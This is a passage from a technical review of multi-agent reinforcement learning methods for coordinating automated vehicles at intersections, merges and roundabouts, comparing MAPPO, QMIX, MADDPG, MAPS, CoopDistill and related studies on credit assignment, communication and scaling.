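The actor's parameters are $\theta$, and the sums average over $B$ recorded steps and $n$ vehicles. For vehicle $k$ in recorded step $i$, $o_i^k$ is the observation, $a_i^k$ the action it took and $A_i^k$ the advantage. The ratio $r_i^k$ divides the probability the actor now gives that action by the probability it gave under the old parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$ when the program recorded the step. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. $S$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the actor spreads its probabilities $\pi_\theta$ over the actions. The weight $\sigma$ sets how strongly training encourages the vehicles to keep trying different actions.

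Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a car braked when the probability of braking was 40 percent. If the advantage was positive, the objective increases as the probability rises to 48 percent, then stops increasing; if it was negative, the objective increases only as the probability falls to 32 percent. If an update makes an action with a negative advantage more likely, the full penalty applies because the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms.

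Yu and colleagues recommend keeping $\epsilon$ below 0.2 and, on hard tasks, making at most ten passes over the same recorded data. They suspect that small updates help because every change in one agent's policy alters the problem the others are learning to solve. They tested these settings on games and simple particle simulations, so the best settings for traffic may differ.

### Independent learning, QMIX and MADDPG

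The simplest alternative to MAPPO is independent PPO (IPPO), in which the critic receives only what the actor receives, without the joint information. Each vehicle therefore learns as though the others were part of its environment. Independent Q-learning takes the same approach but learns action values, which estimate the total reward that will follow each possible action. In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) point out that independent Q-learning is not guaranteed to settle on a stable policy, although it is often surprisingly hard to beat.

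QMIX learns a value for the whole team and divides it among the vehicles. Each vehicle's network gives a value $Q_k$ for each of its own actions, and a mixing network combines the values for the chosen actions into a team value $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The mixing network uses the full state during training, but it has to satisfy

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_k}\ge 0\quad\text{for every vehicle }k$$

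so a higher value for one vehicle never lowers the value for the team. When each vehicle picks its own highest-valued action, the result is therefore also the joint action with the highest team value. Five cars with three actions each need to compare only 15 values, instead of 243 joint actions.

This constraint is a problem at a junction, where a car's best action can depend on what another car does at the same moment. Suppose cars A and B are about to enter a conflict zone, and the team gets 10 points if only one goes, nothing if both wait and −100 if both go. An older method, value decomposition networks (VDN), represents the team value as the sum of one value per car. The right-hand column shows the closest such sum when all four combinations of actions are equally common in the training data.

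| Action of A | Action of B | True team value | Closest sum of separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yield | 10 | −20 |
| Yield | Go | 10 | −20 |
| Yield | Yield | 0 | 30 |
| Go | Go | −100 | −70 |

The sum is highest when both cars yield, so both wait. QMIX can fit the true values more closely, but not exactly. An exact fit would require A's value for going to be higher than its value for yielding when B yields, and lower when B goes. The problem is less severe in real driving than in this single choice, because a car can respond half a second later to what the other has begun to do.

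MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, suits continuous actions such as an exact acceleration. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, give each vehicle its own actor $\mu_k$, which uses local observations, and its own critic $Q_k$, which receives the joint information $x$ and every vehicle's action. The actor's parameters $\theta_k$ then move in the direction

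$$\nabla_{\theta_k}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_k}\mu_k(o_k)\;\nabla_{a_k}Q_k(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)\Big|_{a_k=\mu_k(o_k)}\Big]$$

where $J$ is the vehicle's expected total reward and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over recorded experience. The second factor gives the effect on the estimated reward of braking slightly harder while the other cars do what they did. The first turns that into a change in the actor's parameters. Because every vehicle has its own critic, their rewards can differ, which suits cars with different owners. According to Amato, few researchers still use MADDPG itself, but many later methods have adopted its joint critic.

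It is less clear how much a joint critic helps. Amato explains that, under mild assumptions, joint and separate critics are equivalent in theory, and that joint critics can make updates noisier because they use information about every agent. In most of the games Yu and colleagues tested, MAPPO and IPPO performed about equally well. The exception was Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own hands. With two players, both methods scored about 24 points, but with five, MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8.

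Simulation studies disagree about whether a joint critic helps. Peng, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, found that adding one to their method lowered its success rate and made training unstable in some layouts. They suggest this happened because the set of nearby cars kept changing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, got better results with two critics, one for each car's own journey and one for the traffic as a whole. At an intersection that started with 30 cars, 88.8 percent reached their destinations, compared with 72.7 percent for an independent version of the same basic algorithm. The collision rate was 3.9 percent instead of 21.8 percent, although journeys took slightly longer. COIN also changes how the cars share credit and how the critic weighs their neighbours, so the improvement can't be attributed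 to the second critic alone.

A joint critic can also discourage useful behaviour if it receives only the true state. Suppose a car can't tell whether a building is hiding a van. The car benefits from creeping forward for a better view, but the critic already has the van's position, so its estimate doesn't rise when the car gets that view. Amato warns that such critics can be arbitrarily wrong when vehicles have partial information. Critics that also receive the vehicles' past observations avoid this bias and often perform best.

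### What makes junctions hard to learn

Every car has to learn while the others are changing. Car A might find early in training that cars from the right usually brake, and so stop braking itself. If those cars later learn to go first, A's habit becomes dangerous. Old recordings also become misleading because they show how the other cars used to drive. Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG's critic for this problem. It takes every agent's actions as input, and given those actions, the probabilities of what happens next don't depend on the policies that chose them. However, the actors still have to adapt to each other.

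It is also hard to work out which car deserves credit for a good outcome. Lowe and colleagues analysed a game in which each agent chooses between two actions and the team earns a reward only if all of them match. The chance that a single trial pushes the policies in the right direction halves with each added agent. Traffic rewards are rarely that strict, but when Peng and colleagues rewarded each car with the average reward of all cars on the road, the success rate fell to zero in all five of their layouts. With 30 cars, a good decision that raises one car's own reward raises that average by only a thirtieth as much.

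One remedy is to compare the outcome with what the team would have earned if the car had acted differently. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), another of the methods that Amato describes, calculates the advantage of car $k$ as

$$A_k=Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'\mid h_k)\,Q(\mathbf h,a',\mathbf a_{-k})$$

where $\mathbf h$ contains every car's history, $\mathbf a$ is the joint action and $\mathbf a_{-k}$ the actions of the other cars. Suppose the team value is 30 if the car yields and 20 if it goes, and its current policy does each half the time. The average is 25, so yielding earns a credit of 5. If cars elsewhere add 100 points to both outcomes, the credit is still 5. COIN uses a related baseline that leaves out the car's own action. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on the team value alone can produce "lazy agents", which collect rewards that other cars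 have earned.

Rewarding each car only for its own progress has the opposite drawback. Peng and colleagues found that cars trained this way rushed into the middle of the intersection and blocked one another. In their own method, each car's reward is

$$r=\cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{own}}+\sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{nearby}}$$

where $r_{\text{nearby}}$ is the average reward of the cars around it. At $\varphi=0°$ a car is selfish, at 45° it gives both terms equal weight, and at 90° only the neighbourhood counts. Training adjusts the angle according to its effect on all the traffic. At the intersection, the success rate was 60.5 percent with selfish rewards, 66.8 percent with neighbourhood rewards alone and 79.0 percent with the learned mixture, averaged over eight training runs.

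Rewards can also teach cars to wait. In the earlier example based on the rewards of Lifshits and colleagues, a car scored 15 points for crossing, −310 for an early crash and −250 for never crossing. Trying to cross therefore scores better on average than never crossing unless the chance of a crash exceeds 82 percent. Without the penalty of 5 points per step, the three scores would be 50, −300 and 0, and trying would score better only if the chance of a crash were below about 14 percent. Cars may well crash more often than that early in training, so they could learn to wait before they learned to cross safely. Too high a penalty is also dangerous. At 7 points per step, a car would lose 350 points by never crossing and 314 by crashing early, so a car that found no gap would score better by crashing.

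In *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute over-cautious driving to random exploration, which rarely finds the coordinated manoeuvres that would earn higher rewards. They therefore add one reward for reaching new patterns of interaction between cars and another for actions that fit together.

Finally, two cars may both yield or both go. If they use the same network and approach in mirror-image positions, they have the same inputs and so the same probability of going. If that probability is 50 percent, both go in a quarter of cases. If it is 10 percent per step, then at each step exactly one goes 18 percent of the time, both go 1 percent of the time, and otherwise they wait and try again. About one standoff in 19 therefore ends with both going. If the cars instead always take their most probable action, as they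 often do in tests, they either both go or both keep waiting.

Amiri, in *V2V Cooperative Intersection Negotiation (Multi-Agent PPO)*, gave each simulated car a token to break ties between cars due to arrive at the same time. Swapping a low token for a high one changed the trained policy's action in only 1.2 percent of states. The cars relied on timing instead, braking in 20 percent of states when a crossing car was due within 4 seconds and never when it was far away. The token may have been unnecessary because exact ties almost never occur when positions and speeds vary continuously. But the simulated cars measured positions perfectly. With sensor errors, two cars due at nearly the same time could each calculate that it would arrive first.

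Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *TSC*, train cars to predict which one leads in each encounter. During training, the program uses the simulator's record of where the cars went next to identify paths that cross or weave together, and sets a priority for each pair of cars. The network learns to predict these priorities from a car's own observations, and the following car predicts the leader's action before choosing its own. Because the cars exchange no messages, two cars with different views of an encounter could both predict that they lead.

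### Handling a changing number of neighbours

A basic neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of cars near a junction changes constantly. The usual solution is to give the network a fixed number of slots for neighbours. In Amiri's network, six numbers describe the car itself and seven describe each of four neighbours, which makes 34 inputs. One of the seven indicates whether the slot is in use, because an empty slot filled with zeros could otherwise be mistaken for a real car.

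A car that has no slot in the policy's input cannot affect the policy's action. Suppose there are four slots, all filled by cars queuing in the next lane, while a fifth car approaches fast on the crossing road. The input is the same with or without the fifth car, so if that car is there in one of every ten such scenes, the policy must either brake in all ten or risk a crash in one. More training cannot remove this choice, although a policy with memory might be able to use an earlier observation of the fifth car.

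The choice of neighbours therefore matters as much as the number of slots. A car waiting 5 m away in the next lane may be harmless, while one 40 m away on the crossing road, travelling at 15 m/s, will arrive in under 3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues select neighbours by learned priority because distance alone can miss such conflicts. Han and colleagues keep up to six vehicles that they judge most relevant.

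Amiri trained the policy with six cars, so each car always lacked data on one of the five others. When the same policy drove ten cars, the share of episodes with a collision rose from 4.1 to 42.3 percent. Each car then lacked data on at least five others, but the traffic was also denser than in training, and the test does not separate the effects of missing data and denser traffic.

Averaging the neighbours' data also gives an input of constant size. Peng and colleagues found that a critic given the average of all cars within 10 m trained more stably than one given a list of the four nearest. However, an average can hide a conflict. One car 20 m to the left and another 20 m to the right, both approaching at 10 m/s, average to a single stationary car in the middle of the junction.

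Attention avoids this by giving each neighbour its own weight. In the form that COIN uses, car $i$ combines data on the others as

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,z_{ij}}}{\sum_{m}e^{\,z_{im}}},\qquad h_i'=f\Big(\sum_j\alpha_{ij}Wh_j\Big)$$

where $h_j$ is a list of numbers describing car $j$, $z_{ij}$ a learned score for how much car $j$ matters to car $i$, $W$ a learned matrix and $f$ a simple non-linear function. The formula accepts any number of cars, and their order makes no difference. If one crossing car has a score of 2 and two others have scores of 0, the crossing car gets 79 percent of the weight. With ten cars at score 0 instead of two, its share falls to 42 percent, so an important car can still lose influence in a crowd unless training gives it a much higher score.

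A graph network applies such a step repeatedly, treating each car as a node and linking cars that may affect one another. After one layer, the numbers representing a car include data on its neighbours, and after two, data on its neighbours' neighbours. COIN's graph network has two layers and links every pair of cars, so 30 cars have 435 links. COIN uses this network only in the critic, where the simulator supplies all the data. In the actor of a real car, a graph network could include only vehicles that the car's sensors detect or that report their positions by radio.

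### From no messages to a central message

Methods differ in how much information cars share. In some, such as TSC, cars exchange nothing and infer what the others will do from how they move. In others, cars share their positions and speeds, which reveals cars hidden behind buildings. Cars can also share intentions, such as a planned turn or entry time, so that others don't have to guess where they are heading. The claim broadcasts of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues did this with a hand-written rule. A central message goes further still, because one computer combines all the data before the cars choose their actions.

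Amiri measured the value of sharing positions by training the same network with and without a radio link. Each car could detect others within about 14 m, and the link added the distance, speed and approach road of cars up to 70 m away, with 10 percent of messages lost. Over three training runs of each version, the link reduced collisions from 22.7 to 4.7 percent of episodes. It also raised the average speed from 4.3 to 5.9 m/s. Amiri attributes the benefit to earlier warning, and notes that a longer-range sensor would provide some of it without any radio.

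The cars also came to depend on the link. When half the messages were lost, the collision rate was 20.7 percent, about the same as for cars trained without radio. At 70 percent loss it was 37.7 percent, clearly worse than for cars trained without radio, even though both groups had the same onboard sensors. A car using such a policy would need either a second policy for radio failures or training that includes them. The simulation also dropped each message independently, whereas a real link can fail for several seconds at a time.

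### MAPS

Lifshits and colleagues presented the Master-Agent Proto-plan System (MAPS), described earlier, in July 2026. Its Master network broadcasts four numbers to the cars, a message the researchers call a proto-plan. The Master and the cars developed a use for these numbers during training, without anyone assigning them a meaning. The message stays the same length however many cars receive it.

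The researchers designed 18 scenes by hand and rotated each to face four directions, which gave 72 layouts. Five cars start up to 75 m from the intersection at 20 m/s. Three of them learn, and the other two hold their speed regardless of what happens. Both the Master and the cars train with PPO. They first learn together, then alternate, with one fixed while the other learns. The Master's reward at each step is the reward of the car that did worst, which discourages sacrificing one car for the rest. When the researchers used the average instead, the success rate in tests was only 80 percent.

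MAPS was compared with VN-MADDPG, a version of MADDPG that varies how much the cars explore at random, and QMIXwD, a version of QMIX that first learns from demonstrations.

| Method | Collisions in 900 training episodes | Collisions in 100 test episodes | Average steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 21 | 0 | 7.8 |
| VN-MADDPG | 132 | 35 | 12.7 |
| QMIXwD | 147 | 31 | 13.2 |

The difference is large, but the 100 test episodes came from the same 72 layouts as the training episodes. The result shows that MAPS can solve scenes it has trained on and gives little evidence about how it handles new ones. Drawing 100 times at random from 72 layouts also covers only about 54 of them on average, and with fixed starting positions and no randomness in the policy, a repeated layout adds no new evidence.

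All the results also come from a single random seed, 42, which sets the network's initial parameters and the random choices during training. Lifshits and colleagues report that the reduction in training collisions is statistically significant, but their calculation covers chance differences between episodes, not between training runs. Differences between runs can be substantial. In Amiri's three runs without radio, the collision rate had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points.

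The training schedule may explain part of MAPS's advantage. MAPS trained first with one learning car and then with three. In a separate experiment without these two phases, it succeeded in 80 percent of episodes. If the baselines also trained without them, the fairer comparison is 80 percent against their 65 and 69 percent. Every method also trained for at most 45,000 steps (900 episodes of up to 50 steps each), whereas Amiri used 12.9 million per run. The baselines might have caught up with more training.

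The system then controlled five cars without further training and succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes. This is encouraging, but the original scenes already contained five cars. If the new test did too, it replaced two constant-speed cars with controlled ones without making the traffic denser. The Master has only five input slots, so it can't handle a sixth car without a redesign.

Replacing the four numbers with zeros made the average reward collapse, as described earlier, but replacing them with random numbers only reduced it from 56.6 to 25.7. Since a crash subtracts 300 points, this drop of 31 points could reflect at most about ten extra crashes per 100 episodes. The cars therefore drove fairly well even when the message contained no information about the traffic. The test with zeros probably overstates how much they depend on the Master's message, perhaps because constant zeros are unlike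 anything they received in training.

MAPS is only partly decentralised. Each car chooses its own action, so the cars follow a decentralised policy, and the Master does not command individual cars. But decentralised execution, as Amato describes it, needs no communication, whereas MAPS requires a computer that observes every vehicle and broadcasts once a second. If that computer fails, the cars have no data about one another, so MAPS should count as a centralised system for questions of reliability.

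### Copying a central planner

Cars can learn by imitation instead of trial and error. Researchers run a central planner on many simulated scenes and record what each car could observe and the command the planner gave it. They then train a network to produce that command from the car's observation alone. This avoids most of the difficulties with credit and waiting, because the planner has already decided which car goes first and the network receives a correct answer for every example.

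A car that observes only part of the scene may be unable to copy the planner exactly. Suppose a building hides the crossing road, so all scenes look the same to the car whether or not that road is clear. The planner has data on the road, and its command is to accelerate at 2 m/s² in the 70 percent of scenes where the road is clear and to brake at 4 m/s² in the rest.

A network trained to minimise the squared error would output the average command, a gentle acceleration of 0.2 m/s², which is wrong in both cases. A network trained to match the planner's probabilities would accelerate 70 percent of the time whether or not the road was clear. It would accelerate towards a crossing car in 21 percent of all scenes and brake on a clear road in another 21 percent. More examples would not help, because the input does not show whether the road is clear.

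The best action for this car may be one that the planner never demonstrates. For example, it makes sense for a car with a blocked view to creep forward and look down the crossing road, but a planner that already has the data has no reason to do this. Amato notes that central policies usually have no exact decentralised equivalent, and that methods which assume one exists are likely to perform poorly when the central and decentralised solutions differ substantially.

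Some methods try to supply the missing information by training the network to reconstruct the full state from what the car has observed. This can work if earlier observations contain clues, but not if the crossing car has been hidden throughout. Other methods let the cars communicate during training and then reduce or remove the messages.

Cars can also start with imitation and then learn by trial and error, which may let them discover actions such as creeping forward. QMIXwD does this with demonstrations from a simpler learned policy. In CoopDistill, Fang and colleagues keep the central reference running while the cars drive and use MAPPO to learn corrections to it, so the cars never have to reproduce its plan from local observations alone.

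## How learned policies compare as the number of vehicles grows

In CoopDistill, Fang and colleagues compared seven coordination methods on the same scenes at four penetration rates. The most successful method combines a central planner with learned corrections, so the results cannot settle whether central or decentralised control is better, but they do show where learning helps.

### How CoopDistill reaches a decision

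Every half second, a hand-designed central planner computes an acceleration for each CAV. A learned policy then outputs proposed changes, and a program checks them for all the CAVs together.

The planner treats the traffic as a potential game, in which any change that benefits one player also raises a score common to all the players. Each CAV's payoff is a weighted sum of its accelerations over the next 4 seconds, and the weights generally favour speeding up. Suppose cars $i$ and $j$ have conflicting paths and are $d_i$ and $d_j$ from the conflict point, both within an interaction distance $D$. The planner then makes acceleration more valuable for the car it expects to arrive first, and less valuable for the other, in proportion to

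$$(D-|d_i-d_j|)\,(2D-d_i-d_j)$$

If $D$ is 30 m, this comes to 936 for cars 10 and 14 m away but 156 for cars 25 and 29 m away, so near conflicts count more than distant ones. Limits on speed, braking and stopping distance then keep the cars out of occupied space.

In the plan, no CAV could improve its own payoff by changing only its own accelerations. This is a limited guarantee because the planner fixes the weights and limits before it solves the problem, so each car's payoff depends only on that car's accelerations. The planner also follows the estimated order of arrival without comparing other passing orders, so its plan can be far from the best one.

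The learned policy can change a car's acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s² and shift its path sideways. It can also move the car's target arrival time at the next conflict point up to a second earlier or later. A car 16 m from that point at 4 m/s is due in 4 seconds. If the policy delays the target arrival by a second, the target speed becomes 3.2 m/s and the car brakes gently towards that speed.

Before any car moves, the program simulates the next 3 seconds twice, once with the learned proposal and once with the planner's accelerations. It rejects the proposal if a CAV would collide, if a CAV would leave the road or exceed its physical limits, or if the proposal would cause a collision between human-driven cars that the planner's accelerations would avoid. It then scores both simulated futures with

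$$Q=-\bar\ell+10f$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average distance the vehicles still have to travel, in metres, and $f$ is the share that have cleared the scene. With eight vehicles, getting one more through is worth 1.25 points, as much as moving every vehicle 1.25 m closer to its destination. The learned proposal must score at least as well as the planner's.

This check makes CoopDistill partly centralised, because it requires the positions, speeds and paths of all the vehicles and accepts or rejects the proposals for all CAVs together. In tests of a separately trained version, the program accepted 69.2 percent of the learned proposals and used the planner's accelerations the rest of the time. CoopDistill's results therefore do not show what cars could achieve by deciding separately.

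### Seven methods on the same scenes

Fang and colleagues ran each method for 480 episodes per layout, 120 at each penetration rate. Two of the baselines, MAPPO and a multi-agent deep Q-network (MADQN), are learned policies without a joint check. MADQN estimates the value of each action on a fixed list and picks the action with the highest value. Each cell of the table gives the success rate, collision rate and average delay.

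| Method | Merge | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential game | 86.9%, 0%, 13.7 s | 71.7%, 0%, 30.0 s | 86.9%, 0%, 11.5 s |
| First come, first served | 100%, 0%, 15.9 s | 47.9%, 0%, 33.1 s | 60.0%, 0%, 16.1 s |
| Auction | 100%, 0%, 15.9 s | 66.9%, 0%, 30.2 s | 78.5%, 0%, 13.6 s |
| Bargaining planner | 90.2%, 0%, 16.8 s | 98.3%, 0%, 22.0 s | 77.1%, 0%, 13.0 s |
| MAPPO | 100%, 0%, 12.9 s | 97.1%, 0%, 23.5 s | 78.5%, 0.8%, 11.8 s |
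| MADQN | 96.0%, 1.0%, 12.5 s | 98.1%, 0.2%, 20.0 s | 74.8%, 0.6%, 14.0 s |
| CoopDistill | 100%, 0%, 10.3 s | 98.8%, 0%, 21.8 s | 89.0%, 0%, 10.6 s |

CoopDistill has the highest success rate in every layout, though three other methods match it at the merge. It also has the lowest delay except at the roundabout, where MADQN has less. It had no collisions in 480 episodes, but that is far too few to establish a low crash rate.

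Its lead over the potential game is large at the roundabout but small at the intersection, where it succeeded in 427 episodes and the potential game in 417. Chance typically produces a difference of about ten between two independent samples of this size. Running both methods on the same scenes makes the difference more informative, but reusing layouts at several penetration rates makes it less so. Fang and colleagues found a significant improvement over the potential game across all three layouts combined (p < 0.001), but this doesn't establish an improvement at the intersection alone.

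### Why MAPPO wins at two layouts and loses at the third

Plain MAPPO did better than the potential game at the merge and the roundabout but worse at the intersection. Much of this pattern comes from the potential game's weakness. At the merge, even a first-come, first-served rule got every vehicle through, so the potential game's 13 percent failure rate cannot be due to a limit of central control. At the roundabout, the bargaining planner succeeded slightly more often than MAPPO. In each layout, at least one hand-designed method matched or beat MAPPO's success rate, but no single method did so in all three.

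The potential game's fixed paths also prevent it from making room for one car to pass another. In one eight-vehicle merge, CoopDistill moved two cars towards the far lane of the main road, opening space for the cars on the ramp. The scene cleared in about 17 seconds, compared with 34 under first come, first served. At the roundabout, the potential game's success rate fell as more vehicles became CAVs. Fang and colleagues attribute its difficulties there to entering and leaving vehicles obstructing one another.

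The intersection is harder for MAPPO because more paths cross, and a car that enters at a reasonable moment for itself may block a car that others are waiting for. MAPPO failed in 103 intersection episodes, but a CAV collided in only four of them. About 12 percent of all vehicles never cleared the intersection, or more than half the vehicles in a typical failed episode, which is consistent with most failures being deadlocks.

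Despite these failures, MAPPO's average delay at the intersection was almost the same as the potential game's. If a vehicle needs about 10 seconds on an empty road, each stranded vehicle counts as 50 seconds of delay, and the average without stranded vehicles would be about 6.4 seconds for MAPPO and 8.4 for the potential game. MAPPO's cars seem to cross faster when they get through, although this may be partly because the scenes MAPPO completes are easier.

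When every vehicle was autonomous, the potential game and CoopDistill both succeeded in every intersection episode, and CoopDistill's delay was 5.7 percent lower. In mixed traffic, their success rates were 82.5 and 85.3 percent respectively. A planner cannot command human-driven vehicles, so it has to rely on predictions of what they will do.

Fang and colleagues retrained CoopDistill with some parts removed to find out which parts matter. Averaged over the three layouts, the learned versions succeeded in 88.9 to 94.4 percent of validation scenes, compared with 80.7 percent for the potential game. Every learned version kept the joint check, so its contribution is unknown.

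Extra training on hard scenes appeared to help most where many paths conflict. It raised successes from 10 to 15 in the 16 intersection scenes with the most interaction, and added eight successes across all 48 intersection scenes. But in another comparison on the same 48 scenes, after slightly more training, it added only one. The benefit evidently depends heavily on which saved version of the policy the researchers test.

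These results don't show what happens as the number of vehicles grows, because every test scene had between six and ten. Fang and colleagues varied how many of the vehicles were CAVs, but did not vary the total number separately.

### The same learner with more information

Two experiments from 2024 used older methods but are still useful because they changed fewer things at once. In one, Yan, König and Burgard trained the same learning algorithm with local and with full information (*Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, 2024). The local version gave each automated vehicle data on other vehicles within 100 m, and the central version gave it data on all other vehicles.

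Both versions use attention, but the central version's network also combines its computations for each automated vehicle with those for the others, which amounts to communication between the vehicles. The two versions therefore differ in both information and communication, but use the same learning algorithm, simulator and available actions.

The table gives the percentage of arriving vehicles that get through during a 20-minute episode at the highest arrival rate for each layout. The lane drop narrows a road from four lanes to one.

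| Penetration rate | Three-way intersection, local / central | Four-way intersection, local / central | Lane drop, local / central |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.9 / 64.0 | 57.5 / 58.4 | 63.0 / 62.0 |
| 10% | 65.0 / 66.5 | 58.8 / 58.8 | 62.3 / 64.5 |
| 20% | 65.2 / 67.6 | 59.1 / 58.7 | 66.7 / 65.7 |
| 40% | 68.1 / 60.6 | 58.4 / 59.1 | 67.6 / 67.8 |
| 80% | 67.8 / 63.9 | 58.8 / 57.8 | 67.0 / 61.6 |

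At the three-way intersection, the central controller performed slightly better than the local policy when it controlled few vehicles, but clearly worse when it controlled many. At 80 percent penetration, it performed worse in all three layouts. Since a central controller could copy the local policy, its worse performance must come from imperfect learning. Yan and colleagues suspect that distant vehicles complicate training while adding little useful information. They chose the training settings using the central version, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

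They also point to the number of possible actions. At the lane drop, up to 16 automated vehicles may be under control at once, each with six actions, which gives about 2.8 trillion combinations. Sharing one policy among the vehicles only partly solves this problem.

A third controller, from the group's earlier work, supports this explanation. It is also central and has full information, but it has fewer choices to make because it sets virtual traffic signals for the automated vehicles instead of commanding each one. At the highest arrival rate and 80 percent penetration, it got 86.1 percent of vehicles through the three-way intersection and 70.8 percent through the four-way one, far more than either of the other controllers.

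A longer local range helped at the lane drop but not at the three-way intersection. With 2,000 arrivals per hour and 40 percent penetration on both roads, cutting the range from 100 to 50 m reduced the share of vehicles getting through from 99.9 to 86.7 percent at the lane drop, but raised it slightly at the intersection, from 77.9 to 80.1 percent. Vehicles at the lane drop travel faster and further apart, so fewer of the relevant ones are within 50 m.

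The study provides no evidence about whether the policies avoid collisions, because the simulator carries out their commands with its own low-level controls, which prevent crashes. A policy is therefore not penalised for commanding a dangerous manoeuvre.

### A learned and an optimising planner on the same server

The other experiment from 2024 compared two central planners, so both methods had a single decision-maker. In *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024) ran both planners on a roadside server with the same traffic data.

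The optimising planner decides which car in each conflicting pair goes first. It simulates 15 seconds of traffic for each set of priorities it considers and chooses the set that keeps vehicles closest to their speed limits. The learned planner is a graph network trained by reinforcement learning. Klimke and colleagues tested both planners at a simulated T-junction, using 480 starting situations with at most eight vehicles.

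Both planners reduced crossing times and stops compared with CAVs that followed ordinary priority rules. The optimiser was slightly faster in fully automated traffic and left fewer cars stopped on the side road in mixed traffic, but it sent cars through smaller gaps. The table gives the share of situations in which at least one car entered a conflict zone less than a second after another had left it.

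| Planner | Fully automated traffic | Half the vehicles human-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising planner | 35.1% | 26.7% |
| Learned planner | 7.3% | 19.6% |
| Priority rules only | 3.8% | 18.5% |

Klimke and colleagues explain that the optimiser treats a gap of zero as safe. Smaller gaps save time even if the passing order is no better. If eight cars cross in turn and every gap shrinks by 0.4 seconds, the last one gets through 2.8 seconds earlier. A test with the same minimum gap for both planners would show how much of the optimiser's advantage comes from better decisions.

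The optimiser also revises its plan five times a second, while the learned planner does so once every two seconds. The learned planner was trained in continuous traffic but tested in scenes with no new arrivals, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Simulating the cars' full driving software took so much computing power that the test was limited to eight vehicles, so it does not show how either planner performs with a larger fleet.

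### Four meanings of scale

Researchers may call a method scalable because it handles more vehicles in the scene, a higher arrival rate, a higher penetration rate or a larger road network. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The number of vehicles in a scene determines how many pairs may conflict. Eight vehicles form 28 pairs and 16 form 120, so doubling the fleet can more than quadruple the number of conflicts if the road stays the same size. But if the road grows with the fleet, each vehicle may have no more neighbours than before.

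Arrival rate and fleet size are linked. In steady traffic, the average number of vehicles present is

$$N=\lambda W$$

where $\lambda$ is the arrival rate and $W$ the average time each vehicle spends in the area. With 1,500 arrivals an hour and 24 seconds per vehicle, ten vehicles are present on average. If a poor policy raises the time to 60 seconds, there are 25. Continuous traffic is therefore a harder test than a fixed set of cars, because a policy that causes delays then has to coordinate more vehicles.

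In tests by Yan and colleagues at 80 percent penetration, the share of vehicles that got through the three-way intersection varied with arrival rate as follows.

| Arrivals per hour | No coordination | Local policy | Central vehicle control | Virtual signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| 1,500 | 84.9% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 97.2% |
| 2,000 | 65.5% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 92.7% |
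| 2,500 | 53.6% | 67.8% | 63.9% | 86.1% |

At 1,000 arrivals an hour, every method does equally well. At 2,500, the virtual signals are 18 percentage points ahead of the local policy. The local policy lets through a smaller share of vehicles as arrivals increase, although its output still rises from about 985 vehicles an hour to 1,695. Increasing arrivals from 2,000 to 2,500 an hour adds only about 70 vehicles to that output, so the junction is close to its capacity under that policy.

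The same researchers found that coordination helped much less on a motorway ramp. With 4,500 arrivals an hour, coordination at 80 percent penetration raised the share of vehicles getting through from 79.0 to 80.8 percent, and the local and central versions performed equally well. They suggest that the long parallel merging lanes already give drivers enough room to merge on their own.

A higher penetration rate can make traffic worse, depending on how the automated vehicles drive by default. Yan and colleagues also simulated automated vehicles that accept only large gaps. Without coordination, these vehicles queued on the ramp and eventually blocked it for human drivers too. At 80 percent penetration, only about 30 percent of the ramp traffic got through. Training the automated vehicles to cooperate roughly tripled that share, though traffic already on the motorway took slightly longer. If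 traffic improves as penetration rises, the policy may therefore be coordinating well, or the automated vehicles may only be driving more assertively than the simulated people they replace.

A larger road network does not necessarily make each decision harder. If ten junctions are far apart and have eight vehicles each, the network contains 80 vehicles, but a car at one junction has only seven others to consider. Decisions become harder when queues from one junction reach the next.

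Some evidence on larger networks comes from simulated aircraft. In *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026) trained a policy in a single air corridor and ran it without retraining in networks where corridors merge and split. Each aircraft uses its position in the corridor and data on nearby aircraft, expressed relative to its own heading, so a corridor pointing in a new direction gives the policy inputs similar to those it was trained on. Aloor and colleagues report that a separate mechanism for keeping aircraft apart would be needed less than 5 percent of the time, even in congested networks.

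This supports the idea that a policy based on local relationships can work in a larger network, but the evidence applies only partly to cars. The simulated aircraft have a minimum speed, so they cannot stop and deadlock by waiting for one another. The simulation also assumes accurate and timely data on nearby aircraft.

### When fast decisions get worse

A central planner usually takes longer to compute a plan as the number of vehicles grows, but a car whose own network takes input from a fixed number of neighbours can choose an action as quickly among 100 cars as among ten. Its decisions may still get worse as the number of cars grows, so fast computation isn't evidence of good coordination.

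In *Deep-Unfolded Coordination*, Kuperman, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured both the speed and quality of Deep Coordinator. This system learns to speed up a conventional optimiser that plans all the vehicles' movements together; it does not learn a driving policy.

The optimiser works in rounds. It first finds the best trajectory $x$ for each car on its own. It then finds a nearby set of trajectories $\tilde x$ that keeps the cars apart and on the road. In the next round, it adds a penalty of the form

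$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert^2$$

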